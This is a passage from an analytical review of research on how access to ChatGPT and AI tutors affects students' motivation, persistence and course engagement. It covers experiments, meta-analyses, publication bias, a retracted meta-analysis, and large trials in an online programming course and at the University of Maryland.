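None of the differences is significant. (The group sizes differ slightly within the paper. In the order of the columns, the text gives 30, 35, 25 and 27 students, while the table of questionnaire results gives 27, 35, 24 and 28.) Students with ChatGPT rated their own effort at 3.86, slightly above the 3.79 of students with no support, though self-ratings would not reveal laziness that students did not notice or admit. The experiment was small, but it offers no evidence that ChatGPT lowered motivation.

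The claim of laziness is based on the activity logs. Fan and colleagues counted how often students did each of seven activities (orientation, planning, monitoring, evaluation, reading, writing and consulting their support), then calculated how likely each activity was to follow each of the others.

The counts of what students did during revision give little support to the claim that ready answers reduce effort. Students with ChatGPT planned and monitored about as often as students working alone, and they went back to the instructions and the marking rubric more often. They read less of the source material, but so did students with the human expert. Only the checklist group evaluated their work significantly more than students working alone, probably because the checklists included instructions to do so.

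The order in which students worked fits the claim of reduced effort better. Students with ChatGPT tended to cycle between writing, evaluating and asking ChatGPT again, whereas students working alone moved between their writing, the source texts and the instructions. Some of this comes from having a chat window to return to, but students who had one with a human expert did not show the same pattern. They more often went from revising to reading, or between the instructions and an evaluation of their own text. However, students with ChatGPT were more likely to plan before they read than students working alone or with the expert, which does not fit the claim.

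This pattern suggests that students used ChatGPT instead of consulting the source texts and reviewing their own work, and that a good human adviser sent them back to both. It does not show that they tried less hard than they would have alone, so "laziness" is a strong word for it. Fan and colleagues write of "potential" metacognitive laziness and list the lack of a proper measure of it among the study's limits.

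The results for learning are also mixed. Essays revised with ChatGPT improved by about two points more than those in any other group, including the group with the human expert. But the groups did not differ significantly in what they learned about AI in education, or in a transfer test on AI in healthcare. This version of ChatGPT would only give advice, so the trial did not test unrestricted assistance. Some students got around the limit by pasting its example sentences into their essays, which may explain part of the improvement. No student had to write a second essay without help, so the experiment could not detect the loss of writing skill that critics would expect.

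Researchers in Hong Kong and Australia have since tried to supply the missing measure. AlphaGalileo's *Metacognitive Laziness and Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from May 2026, describes a six-statement scale about using AI to avoid work. One statement ends "so I don't have to think too hard". Among 144 undergraduates in health subjects, those who agreed more with the statements also reported more disaffection, meaning withdrawal from learning and negative feelings about it. Scores on the scale had no meaningful relationship with engagement. The students answered only once, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether AI use makes students avoid effort or whether students who avoid effort use AI this way.

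A comparison with web search provides better evidence that chatbots lower mental effort. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) randomly assigned 91 university students to use either ChatGPT 3.5 or Google to research nanoparticles in sunscreen and then make a recommendation. Students with ChatGPT reported significantly lower cognitive load, the mental strain of a task, but justified their recommendations less well. Fan and colleagues did not find this combination of lower effort and weaker reasoning. The research task lasted only 20 minutes, according to PsyPost's *Study finds ChatGPT eases students' cognitive load*. The students may also have saved effort on clicking through search results rather than on thinking about sunscreen, and the quality of one recommendation doesn't show what they could do the next time.

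### Giving up after the help ends

If ready answers weaken the will to try, people should give up sooner once the answers stop. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments that tested this with 1,222 American adults. Participants worked through a series of problems, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?" They then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three final problems to solve without AI.

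Participants could skip any problem by pressing a button. Their pay did not depend on their answers and there was no penalty for a wrong one, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a choice not to try. The table gives the results on the last three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Skipped: AI group / no AI | Solved: AI group / no AI | Probability of the skipping gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
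| 1: fractions | 305 | 20% / 11% | 57% / 74% | 0.020 |
| 2: fractions | 585 | 10% / 7% | 71% / 77% | 0.239 |
| 3: reading comprehension | 168 | 8% / 1% | 76% / 89% | 0.008 |

The AI group solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. The difference in skipping was less consistent, and the large gap in the first experiment is the least trustworthy of the three. To make sure participants could do basic fractions, the researchers excluded everyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve earlier problems, but people with GPT-5 could pass that test by copying. The test and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so weaker participants probably stayed in the AI group but were removed from the other group.

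To fix this problem, Liu and colleagues tested everyone beforehand in the second experiment. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar with solutions to problems those participants had already seen, then removed it, so that both groups lost a sidebar. With these changes, the gap in skipping shrank to three percentage points and was no longer significant. The third experiment kept these changes and found a significant gap, but in a much smaller sample. Together, the experiments make a small drop in persistence likely, at least for the few minutes after the help ends.

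Liu and colleagues suspect that people who used GPT-5 for direct answers account for most of the drop. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly used it that way, and they later skipped 13 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification skipped 5 per cent. All the groups had performed about equally well on the pretest, which makes the contrast more persuasive, but participants chose how to use the chatbot. The 37 people in the AI group who said they had not used it at all had in effect done the same thing as the group without it. Yet they solved 89 per cent of the final problems against that group's 77 per cent, so the pretest had evidently missed some difference in skill or determination.

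Skipping may also reflect more than willingness. Someone who has just solved eleven fraction problems by herself has had practice that someone copying answers has not, so the twelfth looks easier to her and she is more likely to try it. The AI group may have skipped more because they had become less able to do the problems, or expected to fail, without becoming less willing to work in general. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers may reset people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel slow. They also suggest that people who never struggle alone may not find out what they can do. The experiments did not test either explanation directly.

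The findings are suggestive at most for students. The participants were adults paid about three dollars for 15 minutes, with no course to pass and no particular reason to care about fractions. A student preparing for an exam has more reason to persist, but also more reason to use a chatbot the next day. The researchers measured persistence immediately, so they cannot say whether the drop lasts an hour.

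### Wasted and useful effort

Defenders of AI help reply that much of the effort in studying teaches nothing. A student may spend twenty minutes hunting for a readable explanation, or an hour phrasing sentences about a subject she barely understands. If a chatbot does that work, she can do less and learn just as much, or spend the time on something more useful.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) provides the best support for this reply. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly allowed some students to use any AI tool, with a ChatGPT account open on the screen, and barred the others from using AI. About two-thirds of the students allowed to use AI did so, and they were free to have ChatGPT write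 the essay.

Students who were allowed AI spent about the same total time as those who were not, but the share they spent writing was about 5 percentage points lower than the other group's 53 per cent. They spent most of the difference reading and searching. They also enjoyed the task more, by 0.66 points on a scale from 0 to 10. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, they scored 6.7 percentage points higher, and a week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. The essays they wrote that week, also without AI, were clearer and more relevant to the question.

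Some of the immediate advantage may come from cheating, since students with AI access broke the test rules more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of it. The lasting advantage is evidence against the idea that access to ready answers always weakens learning. Students in this experiment did less of the drafting themselves, but on average this did not reduce what they knew a week later.

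However, this average combines students who used the chatbot in different ways. Contractor and Reyes used the chat logs to classify 49 per cent of AI users as working with the chatbot, mostly by asking for explanations, and 32 per cent as having it do the work for them. Students in the second group read less and spent less time on the task overall. They also wrote much better essays on the day, but this advantage was gone a week later. Students who had asked for explanations kept more of their gain on the test. As in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, though, students chose how to use the chatbot.

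The laboratory also removed the main incentive to finish the essay quickly, because students could not leave early. At home, students can spend the time a chatbot saves on another course, a job or a film. Contractor and Reyes make this point themselves and do not conclude that wider use of AI would raise learning overall. They cite a 2026 study by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI raised students' scores on real homework but lowered their exam results. The losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually fast and with unusually high marks, which suggests that they had AI do the work.

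Effort counts as useful here if removing it leaves a student less able or less willing to work alone later. To distinguish it from wasted effort, a study would have to randomly assign students to work with or without a chatbot, then measure both what they do during the task and what they can and will do later without help. It would have to record both groups' work in equal detail, separate searching and typing from attempts at the problem, and test the same skill later. If the chatbot group makes fewer attempts but scores as well on the later test, the missing effort was mostly wasted. If it also scores lower, at least some of that effort was useful.

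Researchers need to measure students' willingness to try separately from their skill, because a student who has learned less will also give up sooner. Some weeks after chatbot access ends, they could offer both groups optional problems that nearly everyone in either group can solve, and count how many each student attempts. If the former chatbot users attempted fewer, that would be good evidence that ready answers had weakened their motivation and not just their skill.

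## The case that existing comparisons cannot isolate a chatbot's effect

Most trials of language-model tutors are too small to settle much alone, so researchers have turned to meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies of the same question. In several of these averages, chatbots appear to raise motivation considerably. Critics answer that the averages do not measure the effect of a chatbot, because many of the underlying experiments changed several things at once and because experiments with disappointing results often stay unpublished. The critics could be right about this evidence whatever effect chatbots actually have on motivation.

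### How researchers pool studies, and what they find

*A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 133 studies that compared students using a language model with students who did not, selected from 1,219 records in five databases. Four in five of these studies had 100 students or fewer. The paper reports each comparison as Hedges' g, which is the effect in standard deviations multiplied by 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the number of students. The multiplier corrects a slight tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects, and with 40 students it lowers the result by about 2 per cent.

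The next step is to take a weighted average of the results. Larger studies get more weight because they are more precise, but how much more depends on whether the true effect is the same everywhere. If it were, a trial with 400 students would count ten times as much as one with 40. Huang and colleagues used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ from study to study. If it varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, the larger trial counts only about a third more than the smaller one, because even a perfect measurement in one setting is weak evidence about the effect in others. In a field with many small studies and few large ones, the small studies largely determine the average.

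Huang and colleagues group motivation, interest and enjoyment with self-efficacy and study strategies, and report an average effect of 0.65 SD across 54 comparisons. *A Meta-Review of AI-Powered Chatbots and Their Impact on Learning Outcomes* (2026), which combines 12 earlier meta-analyses, gives a similar 0.61 for affective learning, meaning feelings and attitudes. Wang, McKaller and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Educational Outcomes with Artificial Intelligence*, report 0.74 for academic motivation from 73 studies with 8,342 participants, though they included several types of AI tool.

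An effect of 0.61 would be large. The average student with a chatbot would be more motivated than about 73 per cent of students without one.

Other results are less favourable. *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 articles and found that ChatGPT improved "affective-motivational states" and reduced mental effort but had no significant effect on self-efficacy. The self-efficacy result is some evidence against the theory that tutors motivate students by making them feel competent. *How Does AI-Assisted Teaching Influence K–12 Student Learning?*, a meta-analysis of 26 school studies, found gains in affective outcomes overall but no significant effect on motivation.

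The studies' results also vary more than chance would explain. In the meta-review, I² for affective learning was 76 per cent, which means that an estimated three-quarters of the variation between results came from real differences between studies. Some of these tutors, courses or questionnaires evidently produced much larger effects than others, so the average does not describe any particular one.

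Length of use might be one reason. In the category that includes motivation, Huang and colleagues found an average of 0.96 SD in studies longer than eight weeks and 0.29 SD in those of one to four weeks, the opposite of what a novelty effect should produce. But studies under a week averaged 0.54 SD, so the average did not rise steadily with length, and these figures compare different studies rather than early and late measurements of the same students. Deng and colleagues still list novelty as a possible explanation of their own result and ask for long-term evaluations.

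### The chatbot and everything that came with it

The critics' main argument dates to 1983, when the education researcher Richard Clark wrote that media such as television or computers do not themselves influence learning, and that gains credited to a new medium usually come from a different teaching method or different content. Robert Kozma replied in 1991 that a medium can make some methods possible, so the two work together. Both wanted researchers to separate the effects of medium and method more carefully.

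*ChatGPT in education* (Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to chatbots. It says a result is interpretable only if researchers describe exactly what the chatbot group did, describe what the control group did, and use an outcome that is a valid sign of learning. Weidlich and colleagues checked some of the experiments in Deng and colleagues' meta-analysis, and only a small minority met all three requirements. They add that the pooled effects may understate ChatGPT's benefits as well as overstate them. For instance, if students in a control group used ChatGPT at home, the comparison would hide part of its effect.

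An imaginary writing course illustrates the problem for motivation. One class drafts an essay each week with ChatGPT, which comments on every draft within a minute, while the teacher walks around helping students with their questions to it. The other class hands in its essays and gets a grade back two weeks later. After eight weeks, the first class reports enjoying writing more. The comments may have helped by showing students that they were improving, and the teacher's attention may have helped by making them feel that someone cared about their work. Either could have had the same effect without a chatbot. To isolate the chatbot's effect, the researchers would need a third class that received equally frequent comments from another source and as much of the teacher's time.

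A few experiments come close to this design. In Fan and colleagues' essay trial, students with any of the three kinds of help enjoyed revising slightly more than students with none. The differences were not significant, so they are only weak evidence that students like having help and do not much mind where it comes from. In the multimodal feedback trial, by contrast, both groups got feedback and students still preferred the AI's. A meta-analysis of AI educational agents, *Does Artificial Intelligence-Powered Educational Agents Affect Students' Learning?*, lends some support to the idea that feedback matters most. Its average effect was 0.26 SD overall but 0.66 SD for interventions based on feedback, though these figures are for learning rather than motivation.

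In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) measured how common the problem is. Weidlich is also a coauthor, so the two critiques are not fully independent. The team went back to the 62 studies whose results Deng and colleagues had averaged. Two people separately coded each of the 63 comparisons in those studies between a ChatGPT group and a control group. The table gives their findings. The row on practice covers only the 48 comparisons that tested learning directly.

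| Were the two groups alike in ... | Yes or probably | No or probably not | Too little information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching methods | 11 | 19 | 33 |
| Practice on tasks like the final test | 14 | 6 | 28 |
| Time spent learning | 21 | 4 | 38 |

In 18 of the 19 comparisons where the groups were taught differently, the difference in teaching favoured the ChatGPT group, typically because those students got feedback or help with problems and the control group did not. The coders were lenient in counting teaching methods as matched if both groups received some kind of feedback, and they did not treat ChatGPT's ability to answer each student individually as an unfair advantage. In one comparison they counted as matched, students discussed an image-processing technique with either ChatGPT or a teacher trained to teach through dialogue.

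Lawson and colleagues found that only 6 of the 63 comparisons met all three conditions when they counted missing information against a study, while 43 did when they counted it in the study's favor. One of the six was Stadler, Bannert and Sailer's comparison of ChatGPT with Google.

Lawson and colleagues then looked at the results of direct tests of learning only. They excluded seven comparisons in which the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT during the final test. Of the remaining 41, 27 favoured ChatGPT. Only one of those 27 had clearly comparable groups, 11 did not have comparable groups, and 15 gave too little information to judge. None of the nine comparisons that found no difference had clearly comparable groups either, and seven of them gave too little information to judge, so these counts do not show that unequal teaching produced the positive results.

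Nobody has published the same breakdown for motivation. The first row of the table still applies, because a difference in teaching affects whatever researchers measure afterwards. It may even affect motivation ratings more than test scores, since a week of friendly attention could easily make calculus lessons more pleasant but is unlikely to teach anyone much calculus.

Huang and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by excluding studies in which the control group's learning methods differed in any way besides the language model. Their average for motivation and related outcomes was still high, which counts somewhat against the critics. But the exclusion depended on the published descriptions, and Lawson and colleagues found that just over half of the comparisons they checked lacked the detail needed to judge teaching methods. Huang and colleagues may also have treated feedback from the chatbot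 as part of using it, in which case they would not have excluded a study just because its control group got no feedback.

### Results that never appeared

Publication bias arises when studies with positive, statistically significant results are more likely to be published than others. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on motivation, and 100 research teams each test it with 35 students per group. Two or three teams will find a significant increase by chance. With groups that small, a difference must reach about 0.48 SD to be significant. If journals publish only those two or three papers, the average published effect will be above 0.48 SD, even though the true effect is zero. With 350 students per group, a difference of about 0.15 SD would be significant. Publication bias is therefore one likely cause when small studies report much larger effects than big ones.

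Huang and colleagues found this pattern for the outcomes that include motivation. The average effect was 1.04 SD in studies with up to 50 students, 0.59 in those with 51 to 100, and 0.47 in larger ones. Egger's test, a standard check, confirmed that smaller studies tended to report larger effects (p = 0.0016). Huang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that small, closely structured programmes are better at developing students' independence, which may be partly true. They also point out that a method for estimating the number of missing studies found none, and that it would take 872 unpublished null results to cancel the effect. But that last calculation only concerns whether the average would still differ from zero, and the average could be far too high even if it did.

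*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* (2026), by František Bartoš and colleagues, is the broadest attempt to correct for the bias. They analysed 1,840 effect sizes, all measuring learning, from 67 meta-analyses of AI in education, including tools older than ChatGPT, and found strong evidence of severe publication bias. After adjustment the average effect fell to 0.20 SD, about a third of the unadjusted figure, with a 95 per cent credible interval (the range that probably contains the true average) from 0.00 to 0.32. They found no substantial difference between studies from before and after 2023, and no type of study that showed consistent benefits.

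The other main result from Bartoš and colleagues is a prediction interval of −1.52 to 1.91 SD, the range in which the effect of one more study of the same kind would probably fall. An interval around an average reflects uncertainty about the average and narrows as studies accumulate, but a prediction interval stays wide if studies really differ. If the effects follow a bell curve, about four in ten would be negative, so a school could hardly choose a tutor based on that average.

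For motivation, a rough calculation from Huang and colleagues' figures gives a prediction interval of about −0.4 to 1.7 SD around their average of 0.65. Most new studies would find a benefit, but a trial in which the chatbot group ended up less motivated would not be very surprising. Correcting for missing studies would probably lower this range.

Narrower reviews of learning suggest that the bias is worse in some areas than in others. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, found no sign of it. The average effect on learning was small, staying between 0.06 and 0.21 SD when any single study was left out. Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold (2026) found an average of 0.31 in the first version of a meta-analysis of mathematics learning, which they plan to keep updating and which has only 15 studies so far. These averages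 are not far from Bartoš and colleagues' adjusted figure, which makes a modest positive effect on learning more believable than the large ones. No comparable set of careful estimates exists for motivation.

### A retracted meta-analysis

The most widely read of the favourable meta-analyses has been retracted. Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published it in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* in May 2025, and it had about 492,000 views and 270 citations. They pooled 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT raised "learning perception" by 0.46 SD and learning performance by much more. According to GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026), they also linked ChatGPT to stronger engagement and motivation and suggested that governments promote its use in education.

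The journal retracted it on 22 April 2026. According to the notice, quoted in 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026), "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" undermined the editor's confidence in its conclusions, and Wang and Fan had not replied to correspondence about the retraction. The notice did not list the discrepancies, but other researchers had already named some. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* alleged many mistakes in copying data from the original studies and asked the editors to consider retraction. The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi noticed that 33 of the 51 studies had fewer than 35 students in the ChatGPT group.

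Lawson and colleagues found that one of the 51 articles was a duplicate, one had itself been retracted, one did not compare an experimental group with a control group, and one was another meta-analysis. They also found that 31 of the 51 had appeared in Deng and colleagues' review. The two meta-analyses therefore largely averaged the same experiments, so their agreement was not strong confirmation. Similar overlap may have led the meta-review of 12 meta-analyses to count some experiments several times.

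*Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* reanalyzes the evidence for the claim about students' attitudes. It corrects Wang and Fan's results for publication bias and finds no remaining evidence of a gain in learning perception or of the other two gains. Neither the reanalysis nor the retraction establishes that ChatGPT leaves students' attitudes unchanged, and the retraction is no reason to doubt the better experiments among the 51.

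Wang and Fan's paper may not be an isolated case. Patrick O'Neill audited a sample of meta-analyses of AI in education and concluded that none provided a valid basis for its claims. Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, by Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh, quotes O'Neill's findings that none "had a coherent construct" (a clear definition of what was being measured) and none tested adequately for publication bias. The complaint about constructs applies to much of the evidence on motivation. An average over enjoyment, confidence and study habits could rise because students felt more confident, even if they found the subject no more interesting than before.

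### Missing detail and whole packages

Defenders of the research can fairly object that a poorly described experiment may still have been well controlled. A paper that describes its control group only as "traditional instruction" may have given both groups the same feedback without mentioning it. Of the 63 comparisons, 30 had enough detail for Lawson and colleagues to judge the teaching methods, and in 19 of those the methods did not match. If the same proportion held among the other 33, about 40 of the 63 would be unequal. That estimate could easily be too high, because one obvious difference is enough to reveal a mismatch, while confirming a match takes a full description of both groups. It could also be too low if researchers who report carelessly also design carelessly. Lawson and colleagues accept that the missing information limits what anyone can infer, which is a reason to distrust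 the averages but not to assume they are wrong.

A head teacher might object that it does not matter whether the chatbot or the feedback motivates students, so long as something does. A teacher could in principle comment on every draft within a minute, but not with 150 students, and much of the point of a chatbot is to make such feedback feasible. Lawson and colleagues largely concede this. They think it reasonable to test a whole package against ordinary teaching, provided that researchers attribute the result to the package rather than to the technology alone.

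This is a good answer for anything that comes with the chatbot, such as instant comments. It does not cover extra attention from a teacher or a research team, which a school does not get when it buys the software. It also does not help a school that could spend the same money on marking time, because comparing the chatbot with no feedback at all cannot show which is the better purchase. Whatever a package contains, it will look better than it is if it is tested in small studies and some of them are never published.

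The trial by Li and colleagues at 19 universities avoids some of these difficulties. Because instructors designed the AI aids for their own classes, the researchers tested packages much like those a university would adopt. The trial's size also makes its results less subject to chance than those of a small study. Its data on engagement in coursework make a gain as large as 0.6 SD very unlikely.

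## Whether access to a tutor draws students into a course or away from it

Li and colleagues found no detectable change in coursework when instructors built AI aids into their own classes. In two other large trials, one in a free online programming course in 2023 and one at the University of Maryland in 2025, students with access to a chatbot took part in the course less than students without it. Only about one in seven of those with access ever used the chatbot, which is almost certainly too few for its effects on users to explain more than a small part of the drop.

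### An optional exam in an online course

Nie and colleagues ran their trial in Code in Place, an introductory programming course with students in 146 countries. In the fourth week, 3,581 randomly chosen people out of the 5,831 in the trial got an email about the GPT-4 chat and a button for it on their course home page. The others got neither. Nine days later everyone could take the optional exam.

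| What students did | Change with the offer (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Took the optional exam | −4.3 | −6.9 to −1.7 |
| Finished all the homework for week six | −4.6 | −7.2 to −1.9 |
| Attended the class section in week six | −2.8 | −5.4 to −0.3 |

The researchers ran 15 tests. Running more tests makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance, so they applied a stricter standard to each. The falls in exam participation and homework met that standard, but the fall in attendance did not. Before the fourth week, the two groups had finished their homework at about the same rate. Among 3,581 students, the 4.3-point fall in exam participation means that about 150 people skipped an exam they would otherwise have taken.

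According to Nie and colleagues, every other experiment that they or their co-workers had announced in the same way in this course raised engagement, probably through novelty. Something about this tool, or about what students thought of it, therefore probably lowered engagement here, rather than the email announcing it.

### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

Students offered GPT-4 were less likely to take the exam than students not offered it (44.1 per cent against 48.4 per cent). Among those offered it, 62.4 per cent of the 510 who used it before the exam took the exam, compared with 41.1 per cent of the 3,071 who did not use it. Despite this 21-point gap, the overall rate was low because non-users made up 85.8 per cent of the group (0.142 × 62.4 + 0.858 × 41.1 = 44.1).

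The 21-point gap exists because users differed from non-users before the tool arrived. Users had attended an average of 1.75 out of two class sections, against 1.64 for non-users. The group that wasn't offered the tool must also have included about 320 people who would have used it, but nobody can identify them to compare them directly with the actual users.

If the offer affected only the people who used the tool, non-users would have taken the exam at the same rate, 41.1 per cent, without the offer. Would-be users in the other group must then have taken the exam at a rate of about 92 per cent to bring that group's average up to 48.4. This would mean that using the chatbot for a few days cut participation from 92 to 62 per cent, which is hard to believe, especially as the would-be users were only slightly keener than the rest on the measures taken beforehand.

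If using the tool made no difference to exam participation, the rate among non-users must have fallen from about 46 to 41 per cent. If using it encouraged people to take the exam, the rate among non-users fell even further. Most of the decline therefore probably came from students who knew about GPT-4 but never opened it.

The same arithmetic is a reason to distrust the trial's most hopeful result. Among 180 students from countries that rank low on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, schooling and income, exam participation was 42.3 per cent with the offer and 27.5 per cent without it. The difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, though Nie and colleagues call it encouraging. Only 16 of the 111 students with the offer used the tool. To account for the whole difference, using it would have had to raise those 16 students'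 participation rate by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. Either the announcement itself encouraged students in these countries or the difference is largely chance.

The paper estimates that the tool raised its users' exam scores by 6.8 points out of 100, but the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.3 to 14.1 and the result is not significant after correction. A simpler version of the calculation illustrates the method. Among students who took the exam, those offered the tool averaged 87.0 and those not offered it averaged 86.1. About a fifth of the exam-takers who were offered the tool had used it. If they account for the whole 0.9-point difference, they gained about 4.5 points on average.

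That step is valid only if the offer affected scores solely through use of the tool, an assumption the researchers consider reasonable. But the offer also changed who took the exam. If the roughly 150 people who skipped it would have averaged 77, ten points below the others, their absence alone would explain the difference, even if nobody learned more. The higher estimate of 6.8 points is meant to correct for this by using students' backgrounds and earlier activity to predict the missing scores. The correction works only to the extent that those records capture why people skipped the exam.

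### Why an offer might discourage people who never take it up

A warning shown to students is an obvious possible explanation. Before they could open the chat, they saw a page about its benefits and dangers, which said that depending on GPT could make programming harder to learn, that GPT was sometimes wrong, and that it might give "harmful or unsettling responses". This might well discourage a beginner who was already unsure about the course.

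But few of the non-users can have read the warning on the chat page. The email was cheerful and contained no warning. About 78 per cent of students opened it, but only 15 per cent clicked through to the chat page, nearly the same proportion as used the tool. Most non-users therefore learned only that the course now had GPT-4. The researchers had also written a more positive and a more cautionary version of the text, and students stayed equally engaged whichever one they saw.

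Nie and colleagues suggest several reasons why that news might matter. Nearly half the students had said on their applications that they wanted a programming job, and an email about software that writes code may have made the job look less secure. The fall in exam participation was concentrated among people aged 23 to 40 and among those with some coding experience, whose participation fell by 7.5 percentage points. This fits the idea, though these groups also differ from other students in many other ways. A more direct check compares students with the offer, of whom 43.4 per cent of those who wanted a job took the exam, against 44.7 per cent of the rest. Without the same figures for students who had no offer, we can't tell whether the offer caused this small gap.

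Others may have distrusted AI, or disliked its presence in a course that attracted them mainly for its human teachers. Students who found loops difficult may also have compared themselves unfavourably with the AI. Some may have left because they found ChatGPT a better way to learn. Only about 2 per cent of survey respondents said they had used ChatGPT outside the course, which counts against this last explanation, but students who had left were probably less likely to respond.

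These explanations imply different things about motivation. If students stopped because they thought programming would no longer get them a job, they lost what Ryan and Deci call identified regulation, a reason for doing the work, but may still have found programming just as interesting. The trial took place within a few months of GPT-4's release. Most students today would learn nothing new from an email about what chatbots can do, so the effect might be smaller or absent.

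### A semester at the University of Maryland

The second trial took place in ordinary courses that counted towards a degree. The university's provost was deciding whether to give 40,000 students a chatbot called the Virtual Study Assistant, and asked Jing Liu, an education researcher there, to test it first. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, was built into the website where students find readings and hand in work, and drew its answers from materials each instructor selected. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in October.

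Instructors volunteered for the study. At least two people teaching the same course had to agree before the researchers would assign them at random, according to the University of Maryland's *AI Pilot Research Study*. The final sample had 2,379 students and 30 instructors. Fifteen of the instructors got the assistant, according to Barshay (2026) in *Same researcher, opposite results*. The researchers compared instructors within sets of identical or similar courses, then repeated the comparison using only the sets that contained sections of the same course. The table gives the estimates from a later version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*.

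| Measure over the semester | Sections of the same course | All courses |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 SD | −0.29 SD (p < 0.10) |
| Pages viewed on the course site | −0.37 SD | Similar fall |
| Days active on the course site | −0.51 SD | Similar fall |
| Recorded participation | −0.90 SD | Similar fall |

Recorded participation covers discussion posts, submitted assignments and quizzes. If it follows a bell curve, a fall of 0.90 SD means that about 82 per cent of students without access participated more than the average student with it. That would be a remarkably large effect for any change to a course, especially the addition of a chatbot that most students ignored. Homework scores were unchanged or lower. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college as for other students.

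About 15 per cent of students with access used the assistant at least once. Of their requests, 73.8 per cent were for information, explanations or solutions, 11.3 per cent were for practice or help preparing for tests, and 0.7 per cent were for feedback on the student's own work. Asking for an explanation may be the start of hard thinking, so Liu, Sweet and colleagues are right not to treat the 73.8 per cent as proof that students were avoiding effort. The low share of feedback requests matters more for the argument that tutors motivate students, because that argument depends on a chatbot finding the faulty step in a student's attempt, and students rarely showed it one.

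Two weeks after the paper appeared, the education professor Brendan Bartanen published a detailed critique, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026). He praised the trial's ambition but judged its main claims "at best, unsupported". About 40 per cent of users had only one session, and one or two science and mathematics courses accounted for most of the use. By default the assistant answered questions directly, and only two instructors ended the term with the mode that guides students to an answer. Bartanen thinks it misleading to call this tutoring. More importantly, he would expect the offer to have an effect close to zero when so few people took it up.

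The estimates are hard to believe once they are divided by uptake. If only users were affected, and about 15 per cent of students in the compared sections used the assistant, it would have had to lower each user's grade by about 2.5 SD and participation by 6 SD. A fall of 2.5 SD would take an average student to the bottom 1 per cent of the class, and a fall of 6 SD is absurd. Bartanen accepts that the estimates could still be real, but only if access changed students' behaviour in some way other than through their use of the assistant.

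Liu's team does not seem to have answered him directly. However, their later version replaces "AI tutoring" with "access" in its title, and its abstract adds the weaker estimate for all courses. The abstract also changes "may displace" to "may reduce" in describing the assistant's effect on engagement with existing activities. Jennifer King Rice, the provost and a co-author, is more cautious than either abstract. "We don't have clear findings from the study," she told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*. The university has not yet made the assistant more widely available.

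### Did the chatbot replace the course website?

A student can ask the assistant when her essay is due instead of opening the syllabus, so the site records one fewer page view even though she has lost nothing. Liu, Sweet and colleagues expected some of this. They also found that users were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they had asked their instructor fewer questions and sent fewer messages, so the assistant may have replaced some contact with people too. But students chose whether to use it, and those who preferred not to approach an instructor may have used it more.

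Replacement cannot explain much of the fall, though. The 85 per cent who never opened the chatbot could not have used it in place of course pages. Nor can a chatbot submit a quiz, and quizzes, posts and assignments fell more than page views did. Even among users, questions about deadlines and similar matters seem to have been rare, at 7.6 per cent of 3,460 requests according to *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a blog post hostile to AI in schools.

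Other experiments suggest that a tutor need not draw students away from their materials. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly gave 334 university students a textbook alone, a textbook with an AI tutor available only after they had read by themselves, or a textbook with the tutor available throughout. The students were preparing for an exam on which they could earn a reward. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD without reducing the effort students put into reading, and unrestricted access worked better than restricted access. This shows that replacement is avoidable, but it doesn't rule out replacement at Maryland, because one exam with a reward is a much stronger reason to read than a semester of routine coursework.

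An older kind of chatbot had the opposite effect from Maryland's. In *Let's Chat*, Meyer, Page and colleagues tested a chatbot that sent messages to students in large undergraduate courses but did not generate its own text. Students' grades rose, and they made more use of academic support such as tutoring. This chatbot contacted students first and directed them to help from other people, whereas Maryland's responded only when students asked it questions.

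### Did students make less effort?

Fewer submissions and lower grades would be expected if students with a chatbot stopped trying. The two results are not fully independent, because missing an assignment usually lowers a student's grade. Few students used the assistant, so any loss of effort must have spread by some means other than using it.

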